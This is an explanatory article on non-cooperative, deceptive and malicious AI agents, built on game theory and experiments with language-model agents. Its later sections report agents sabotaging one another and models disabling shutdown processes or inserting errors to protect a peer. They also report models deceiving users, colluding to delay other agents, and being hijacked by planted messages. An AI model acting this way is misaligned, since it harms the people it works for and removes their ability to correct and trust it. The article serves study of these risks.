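# Non-Cooperative, Deceptive and Malicious AI Agents in Multi-Agent Systems

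## Agents, games and failures of cooperation

A multi-agent system is a setting in which what each agent achieves depends partly on what other agents do. Examples include road traffic, auctions, fisheries and arms races. In the newest examples, the agents are AI systems that interact while trading, negotiating or writing software for different people. Such an agent may help the others, but it may also profit at their expense, lie to them or set out to harm them. Much of the theory about these interactions comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other parties' choices. Game theory took shape in the 1940s and 1950s.

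### Language-model agents and their principals

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a loop. The system perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, and repeats this until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. In most current AI agents, a large language model does the reasoning. The surrounding software supplies tools (a web browser, a command line, a payment account) and some form of memory, often just files of notes that the model can reread. A chatbot asked about a bug gives advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

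The boundary between agents and other AI systems is fuzzy, so catalogues of agents have to choose a cutoff. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) includes only systems that can do most tasks on their own but rely on their principal for critical decisions. In practice, this means a system must choose its own tools and have write access to a computer.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent often has several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user. Any of them may have a claim on the agent's behaviour, and their interests may conflict. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. The games below simplify this to one principal per agent.

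### Where agents meet

Encounters between AI agents are best documented in shared software projects, because much of the work happens in public on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that between 22% and 29% of the more than 120,000 repositories they studied had adopted coding agents by February 2026. These agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same coding-agent product.

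Agents from different AI products interact more often than they used to. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 45,269 pull requests that one AI product wrote and another reviewed. There were 57 in the first quarter of 2025 and 25,492 in the third. That is still only about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests they identified. Some developers also put agents together on purpose. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 copies of Claude that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in a shared codebase, all for a single principal.

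Markets bring together agents with different principals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and a Claude agent, which interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

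Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some participants were represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the others by Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). A principal can apparently get a worse deal when agents negotiate and not notice. The participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another, so the result reflects unequal skill rather than dishonesty.

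Payment companies expect more of this traffic. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service for very small, very fast payments between agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). The launch reflects what the company expects and is little evidence of how many agents already pay each other.

### How they differ from human partners

The most basic difference is that AI agents can be copied. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but duplicating it costs very little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can therefore spread the training cost over millions of instances. This lets one principal deploy a very large number of agents.

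Agents built on the same model also tend to act alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with agents deployed across organisational boundaries, lists as a hazard "model monoculture", in which agents that share a base model, training heritage or prompt have the same blind spots. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model started writing a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name, which would be unlikely among 30 human programmers.

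Much of the honesty in human dealings depends on people remembering and recognising each other. A shopkeeper remembers the supplier who cheated him and tells the neighbours. An AI agent, however, may begin each job with only its instructions and whatever notes the software has kept, and its next partner may be unable to tell it from a thousand other instances. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation at stake and no court to turn to.

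### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies each run an agent that needs the same online service, and the service can handle only a limited number of requests. Each agent can keep to a fair share (cooperate) or flood the service with requests to get its own jobs through first (defect). Something similar happened when Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

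Game theorists describe such a situation with payoffs, numbers that express how well each outcome serves each agent's goal. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game, the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can stay silent or testify against the other. The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation to defect (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0).

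In a single round, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A gets an average of 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, by defecting. The difference, 1 + *p*, is always positive and is largest when B is certain to cooperate, so trust alone strengthens A's incentive to defect. B faces the same payoffs, so B also does better by defecting.

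Mutual defection is therefore the game's equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by departing alone. An agent that switched to cooperation by itself would fall from 1 to 0. None of the other three cells passes this test, because in each of them at least one agent is cooperating and would gain by stopping. A promise beforehand does not help if nothing enforces it, since the payoffs are the same after the promise as before. (Repeated play can help, because each agent can then answer the other's last move.)

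Both agents would still be better off at 3, 3 than at 1, 1. Economists say an outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation is on the frontier, but mutual defection is not. The two lopsided outcomes are also on it. At 5, 0, for example, B can do better only if A does worse, so the outcome counts as efficient, however unfair it is.

The payoffs show which choices would benefit a player, but they are not a prediction of what a language model will do, because nobody built these models simply to maximise payoffs. Experiments are needed to find out how they behave in such games.

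One argument for cooperating even in a single round is especially strong for AI agents. If B is a copy of A, B will probably make the same choice as A, so A should expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s, when Douglas Hofstadter called it "superrationality". Philosophers associate it with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about whatever is connected with it. With the payoffs above, if the two choices match with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, so A still gets more by defecting, whatever B does. Similarity alone also leads the agents to the same choice without favouring mutual cooperation (3 each) over mutual defection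 (1 each). In a repeated version with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive setting because the parties' interests partly agree (both prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1) and partly conflict (each would most like to defect alone). Mixed-motive settings lie between contests such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and games of common interest. Changing the agents' goals can turn the dilemma into a common-interest game, even if the service, its limits and the available actions stay the same. Suppose that one company owns both agents and cares only about their total score. Each agent then scores 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is always the better choice.

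### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, Hammond and colleagues base their classification of failures on the same distinction. They classify failures by whether the agents' objectives are the same, mixed or opposed, and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same objective. Drivers all want to avoid a crash, and they can drive on either the left or the right, as long as they all choose the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 for copies without this training.

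Shared codebases offer a current example. Xu and colleagues replayed the merging of overlapping pull requests and found that 19.8% of pairs from a single product conflicted, as did 41.7% of pairs from two different products. Often one agent had deleted a file that the other was editing, or both had created the same file with different contents. Programmers call these merge conflicts, but in the terms used here they look more like miscoordination, since both agents are presumably trying to improve the same program.

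Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but the evidence so far is mixed. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents left most of their work unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged it.

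Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier. That includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake where nobody has attacked anyone. Mutual defection in the table is also conflict. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gains a little convenience, but if every assistant does this, nobody can get a table.

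Under this definition, an agent that exploits a trusting partner has not produced a "conflict", because the outcome 5, 0 lies on the Pareto frontier. The definition covers only wasteful outcomes, so identifying wrongdoing also requires concepts such as defection, deception and malice.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people outside the group do not want. Suppose A and B are rival sellers, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The 3, 3 outcome is then bad for customers, who pay the higher prices but whose payoffs are not included in the table.

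Hammond and colleagues think conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as agents become more capable, because these failures come from the agents' incentives. They name seven risk factors behind the failures: information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), network effects (a small change in a few agents or links alters the whole group), selection pressures (training and competition favour bad dispositions), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops), difficulties with commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group shows goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security (the presence of many agents opens new lines of attack).

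### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Most research on AI safety has concerned one system and, at least implicitly, one human. Its central problem is alignment, which Hammond and colleagues define as ensuring that an individual system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. They argue that solving alignment would leave much of the multi-agent problem unsolved, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous results together.

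Suppose the two agents in a prisoner's dilemma are perfectly loyal, meaning that each agent's payoffs are exactly its principal's. Both agents still defect, for the reasons already given, and each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, so examining either one alone would reveal nothing to correct.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned systems can form a problematic collective. He goes further than Hammond and colleagues by arguing that even an aligned collective may do harm once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. The paper presents arguments but no experiments.

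The experimental evidence is less clear-cut than the theory. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model it tested began to sabotage one another, so incompatible instructions were evidently enough to cause conflict. But no principal had asked for sabotage, so these agents were arguably misaligned by the ordinary standard too. Behavior also varied considerably between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

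This definition of alignment is arguably too narrow. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge a "thick" sense of the word, in which an aligned system also does what is good. An agent aligned in this sense would count the other side's losses as well as its own principal's. If both agents did so, they would be playing the common-interest version of the game and would cooperate. If only A does so, A cooperates whatever B does, B defects, and A's principal gets 0 instead of the 1 that a narrowly loyal agent would have obtained. A principal who expects to meet agents like B therefore has a reason to choose a narrowly loyal agent.

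## Non-cooperation, deception and malice told apart

A non-cooperative agent, such as a narrowly loyal one, ignores other agents' payoffs. A deceptive agent gets what it wants by causing false beliefs. A malicious agent aims to make another agent worse off. These differences matter for prevention because a fine that makes defection unprofitable stops a non-cooperative agent, but a malicious one may pay the fine and carry on. A fine also has no effect on a lie that nobody has noticed.

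### Indifference and malice as weights

Non-cooperation and malice both concern the value that an agent puts on other agents' results, and one number can express that value. Suppose A chooses as if to maximise

*U* = (A's payoff) − α × (B's payoff).

If α is zero, A is indifferent to B and therefore non-cooperative. If α is above zero, B's losses count as gains for A, and A is malicious. If α is negative, A cares about B. At α = −1, A gives B's payoff the same weight as its own, which produces the common-interest version of the prisoner's dilemma.

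Indifferent and malicious agents both defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so their choices in that game don't distinguish them. Their choices can differ when agent A has the option to give up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 3 units of agent B's. If α is the value A places on each unit B loses, A loses 1 and gains 3α by accepting. An indifferent agent, with α = 0, therefore refuses, while an agent with α above 1/3 accepts.

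*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) applies the same subtraction to every cell of a payoff table and calls the weight the "degree of spite". At a weight of 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a zero-sum game. A's payoff is 5 if A alone defects, −5 if B alone defects, and 0 if both make the same choice. Mutual cooperation (3, 3) is therefore worth no more to A than mutual defection (1, 1), because only the difference between the agents' original payoffs counts.

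Economists have used such weights to explain odd bidding. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an ordinary bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to her. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) subtracts α times the winner's surplus from each loser's payoff. If there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and α is 1, then the best bid against a rival who bids honestly is (*v* + 1)/2, where *v* is the bidder's own value. A bidder who values the item at 0.4 therefore bids 0.7. She sometimes wins at a loss, but she gains more, by her own valuation, from raising the price her rival pays when he wins.

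Papers differ in the scale they use and in what they call "malicious". In *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, a player's utility is (1 − α) times its own profit minus α times the rival's, and only a player with α = 1, who gives no weight to its own profit, counts as malicious. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) also uses the word narrowly, for players whose only aim is to maximise social cost. On the scale introduced earlier, such a player is the limit as α grows without bound. The broader usage suits AI agents better, because an agent can seriously damage a rival while still doing its principal's work.

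A bidder may also show a positive α in one game because it expects to gain later from a rival's loss. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham) mentions closed markets, where such gains are likely. The bidder's α returns to zero once its own payoff includes them. Shareholders, according to *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025), usually refuse to take a loss just to inflict a larger one, so they would harm a rival only when it costs them nothing. No positive α captures this exactly, because an agent with any positive α would accept a loss to inflict a large enough harm. An agent that harms others only when it is free to do so still aims at their loss and so counts as malicious, although giving it the chance to pay to harm them would not reveal this.

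Indifference differs from defection. An indifferent agent cooperates as long as cooperating benefits it, and even an agent that gives B's payoff a tenth of the weight of its own defects in the single-round dilemma. "Non-cooperative" here also has little to do with non-cooperative game theory, where the term means only that nobody outside the game enforces agreements. The drivers choosing a side of the road are playing a non-cooperative game in that sense, though their interests coincide completely.

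Indifferent agents can do a lot of harm without malice. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for cheap computing time. Some pairs came to favour each other and persistently delay the rest, though nobody had instructed them to.

### What counts as deception

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Deception does not require lying, since a footballer can deceive an opponent with a feint. Saying something false is also not enough, because novelists and people who make honest mistakes do so without deceiving anyone.

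Francis Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule restate it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

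The definition uses a structural causal game, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some of the variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. Equations determine how each remaining variable depends on its causes. Once every agent has a policy (a rule for choosing given what it observes), the game becomes an ordinary causal model, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains. An analyst can then set one variable to a chosen value and work out what else would change.

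Belief and intention can both be defined by how an agent's choices would change under different conditions. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is the reason for its choice. This is the case if some other policy would serve the agent just as well once the outcome was guaranteed whatever it did.

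Suppose A sells B a dataset with missing files and describes it as complete. A intended the purchase, because an honest description would have served A equally well if B were certain to buy whatever A wrote. B believes the description, because it pays what it would pay after seeing a full set of files and would not have bought the dataset after seeing the gaps. A does not act as though the dataset is complete, because it refuses refunds only on datasets with gaps, including this one. A has therefore deceived B. If A behaved the same way whether or not files were missing, its behavior would not show what it believed about the gaps.

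The definition requires only that S lacks the belief, so a seller that doesn't know whether the files are there can deceive by saying they are. The definition also covers misleading but true statements, which may be more common than false ones. In a game that Starace and colleagues built, a deceptive character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so checking its statements for falsehoods would have missed nearly all of its deception.

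Nothing in the three conditions mentions T's loss or how S values T's payoff. An agent with any α can deceive.

### Ascribing beliefs and intentions to a language model

Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is contentious. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Even so, they think beliefs are harder to ascribe to language models than to animals. An observer who knows that a dog is hungry can infer from its movements where it believes the food is. With a language model, the observer usually knows neither the goal nor the belief.

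Smith and colleagues also point out that much apparent deception may be reflexive. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting by reflex, as the opossum does.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is deceiving anyone. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was prompted to act as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. The model gave a false assurance, but included stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false statement about itself may have been sincere.

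More recent evidence suggests that belief is less troublesome. Smolin and Wilder (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026) asked models for 16 different judgments and decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results cover yes-or-no facts that the models had no reason to hide. Inferring the beliefs of a model suspected of lying is harder.

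Intention is harder to establish. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural test: if an agent acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed, that outcome was among its reasons for acting. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 only urged them to call for help. Once told that an ambulance was already on its way, it gave the advice about aspirin, which suggests that it had been aiming to get the user help. But the test can give wrong results. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how, but more likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

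Such difficulties have led some researchers to leave intention out of their definitions of deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts as deception any signal from an AI system that leads a receiver to form a false belief and act in a way that benefits the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a similar definition from research on animals, where scientists face the same uncertainty about mental states. The case for this approach is that a victim loses as much whether or not the deception was intended, and that an observer can apply the definition without deciding whether AI systems have intentions.

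The objection to such definitions is that they are too broad. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades without admitting it, yet nothing in the machine selects silence for its effect on anyone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likewise requires a deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts, and *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) includes a deliberate attempt to deceive in its definition.

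The 2023 definition helps here because its conditions are also behavioural, though they require looking at how behaviour varies as well as at a single transcript. For the trading case, Shkolnikov suggests comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and confessing to a trade that never happened, which brings nothing. A model that favours the first is responding to what the falsehood achieves. This is good evidence of deception and requires no view about the model's inner life.

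### Behaviour, disposition and goal

Behaviour is what an agent does on one occasion. A disposition is its tendency to behave that way across a range of situations. A goal is the outcome its choices serve, and it shows in how those choices change when the route to the outcome changes. Defection is a behaviour, and α describes a goal. "Deceptive" normally describes a disposition, since almost any agent might deceive once.

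Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment with the video game CoinRun that shows how easy it is to mistake an agent's goal. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it continued to the end of the level. Its goal had been to reach the end, but every successful training run was equally consistent with wanting the coin. Similarly, an agent that has cooperated for a thousand rounds may care about its partner, or may only have learned that cooperating benefits itself.

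### Hard cases

An agent that announces it will flood a shared service, and then does so, is non-cooperative without being deceptive or malicious. Nobody holds a false belief, and the agent would meet its goal equally well if the others got their jobs done some other way. If it had kept quiet, it would be less clear whether it was deceptive, because philosophers disagree about whether leaving someone with a false belief is deception, according to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). In a causal game, silence is a choice like any other, so it can be deceptive if the agent chose it to influence what the others would do.

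Lying to prevent harm is deception without indifference or malice. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and adds that the right answer will help build a bioweapon. A model that answers wrongly to make the project fail meets all three conditions for deception. It lies because it gives weight to the potential victims, and it would have no reason to thwart the user if the project were harmless. One model, Gemma 3 27B, often gave a wrong letter but then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal", which makes the answer open obstruction rather than deception.

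Sabotage like that in Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks is easy to mistake for malice. Ward and colleagues' test of intention helps by separating intended effects from side effects. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance also destroys a neighbour's car, but losing the car is a side effect, because he would set the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee does intend to resist, but only as a means, and the same is true of an agent that sabotages others for the sake of its task. If the agent would stop attacking once its own work was safe, its α is zero, however aggressive it looks. The truces that ended nearly all runs with Mythos 5 fit this reading, since an agent that valued its rivals' losses would have had less reason to make peace.

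An obedient agent whose principal orders it to ruin a competitor takes on the principal's α. While it carries out the order, it chooses actions because they hurt the competitor, so it is malicious even though the malice began with the principal. Its underlying disposition is still obedience, and it might be harmless under a different principal. An agent that unknowingly passes on a harmful file, by contrast, is only an instrument. Shkolnikov draws a similar line for fraud, attributing the deceptive aim to the human user unless the model itself selects misleading content for its effect.

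An outsider can cause the same conduct by planting a message that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. The agent may then pursue the outsider's malicious goal even though its real principal does not share it. It then makes sense to attribute the malice to the running instance rather than the model. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs can also shift as an instance reasons, so two instances of one model may hold different beliefs. Deleting the planted message might help, but replacing the model's principal would not.

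Agents can also be loyal to each other but not to their principals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect themselves or another model, using misaligned means such as disabling shutdown processes and introducing errors into their answers. A single α cannot describe an agent that treats its peer and its principal differently, but *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) gives each player a separate weight for every other player. The agent's α is negative towards its peer and may be zero towards its principal. If the agent hides what it is doing so that the principal will not intervene, it is also deceptive.

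## Defection in social dilemmas

An agent that maximizes only its own payoff defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If it expects to meet the same partner again, defecting now may lead the partner to stop cooperating later. Whether defecting is still the better choice depends on how much the agent values those later rounds.

### The price of defecting today

The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to payoffs in the next round relative to this one. It may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is five rounds when δ is 0.8.

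Suppose B plays a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. The payoffs are the same as before: 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If A always cooperates, it gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A defects at once, it gets 5 in the first round and at most 1 in every later round:

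5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.8, A gets 15 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. At δ = 0.2, A gets 3.75 by cooperating and 5.25 by defecting, so it defects. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because A will face the same choice then. B's threat is believable, since neither agent gains by cooperating alone once both expect defection. Two agents playing grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5.

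An AI agent that does one job and then loses its memory has almost no future benefits of its own to lose by defecting. Its principal usually does, so an agent loyal to its principal may still have a reason to cooperate, provided that partners can tell that this agent and the next one work for the same principal.

Tit-for-tat is a gentler strategy than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A can exploit this by defecting in every other round, which brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation beats this only if δ is above 2/3, so a forgiving strategy needs a more patient partner. (Grim trigger has a different weakness: one misread move ends cooperation permanently.)

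### Many equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it inevitable. If both agents always defect, neither gains by changing its strategy alone, however patient it is.

According to the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each agent more than the 1 it can guarantee itself by defecting. Some of these equilibria are very unequal. For example, A and B might both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A then averages 4 and B only 1.5, but B still does better than under permanent mutual defection. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection, the pattern is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.84.

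*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a version of this result that covers cooperation in several social dilemmas, and notes that unconditional defection remains an equilibrium in all of them. So the theory does not predict which equilibrium two agents will reach, even if both are patient and reason flawlessly.

### From tournaments to learning agents

In 1980 Robert Axelrod published the results of a computer tournament in which 14 submitted programs, plus one that moved at random, played the prisoner's dilemma against each other for 200 rounds per match. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, submitted by people who knew the earlier result. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, but it won on total points because so many of its matches settled into cooperation. The result depended on which programs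 entered, since reciprocity earns little among programs that always defect, but it made reciprocity the starting point for later research on cooperation.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo et al., 2017) studied agents that learned from rewards, whereas Axelrod's programs followed rules that people had written. In one of its games, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. To defect, an agent had to learn a policy made up of many small movements, rather than choose a single "defect" action.

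### Last rounds, strangers and crowds

Reciprocity works by making future cooperation depend on present behaviour, and a known last round removes that connection. If both agents know that round ten is the last, nothing they do in it can affect a later round, so both defect. Their behaviour in round nine then cannot influence round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't follow this reasoning fully. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts typical human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%.

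The argument fails if agents don't know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation of 89% to 95% through round 15 among language models that could exchange messages and did not know which round would be the last.

Changing partners also weakens reciprocity. Suppose that in each round A meets one of ten partners, chosen at random. With δ = 0.8, the next meeting with any particular partner has an effective weight of 0.29, well below the 0.5 that grim trigger requires. If the partners are anonymous, B cannot direct its punishment at the agent that cheated it. A reputation system can help by letting strangers react to what A did to others.

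In large groups the difficulty is different, and a public goods game shows it best. Each of *N* agents starts with 20 tokens and may contribute any number of them to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and all members share it equally, whatever they put in. An agent that contributes *c* tokens therefore ends with

(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (total contributions)/*N*.

With seven agents, each contributed token creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns about 0.23 to the contributor. Everyone ends with 32 tokens if all contribute fully and 20 if nobody does, yet each agent always does better by keeping its tokens. The next table shows what happens if one agent free-rides, contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. The last column gives the δ needed to prevent this if everyone permanently stops contributing after the first defection.

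| Group size | Free-rider gets | Each other agent gets | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 47.4 | 27.4 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 0.62 |

The required δ levels off as the group grows, so the main obstacles in large groups are noticing free-riders and punishing only them, rather than a lack of patience. In a pair, a free-rider costs its partner 16 tokens. In a group of 100, it costs each other member about a third of a token, which they may not notice. The only punishment available in the basic game is to stop contributing, which hurts 98 innocent members as well as the free-rider.

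In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 players. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as computer programs. Some prompts instructed the models to be selfish, and others to serve the group. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

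In a game about harvesting a shared resource, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, their total was only halfway between the worst and best possible, even when every program had the group-minded instruction. Claude's and GPT's group-minded programs did well at every group size, so cooperation can succeed in large groups, but it depends more on well-designed strategies. The instructions also mattered a great deal. In the public goods game, groups dominated by GPT's selfish programs came close to the worst possible total.

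### How language models play

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several early tests, which found no common style of play across models. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and were slow to retaliate, whereas Llama 3 defected unless its opponent always cooperated. GPT-4 defected permanently once its partner had defected a single time, a strategy known as grim trigger.

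More recent models also differ widely. Affonso tested 25 of them on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The prompt gave the rules, the full history of play and the total number of rounds (ten), and it used neutral letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". The table shows how often three contrasting models cooperated across the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

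| Model | Overall | Round 1 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro reciprocated too, but it defected every time in the last round, when its partner could no longer respond. A partner that saw only the first nine rounds could easily mistake Gemini's conditional cooperation for Claude's. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did.

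Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be applying backward induction here. Claude rarely cooperated after a defection, so much of the fall in cooperation from almost 100% to 57% could be retaliation against hostile opponents rather than a response to the approaching end of the game.

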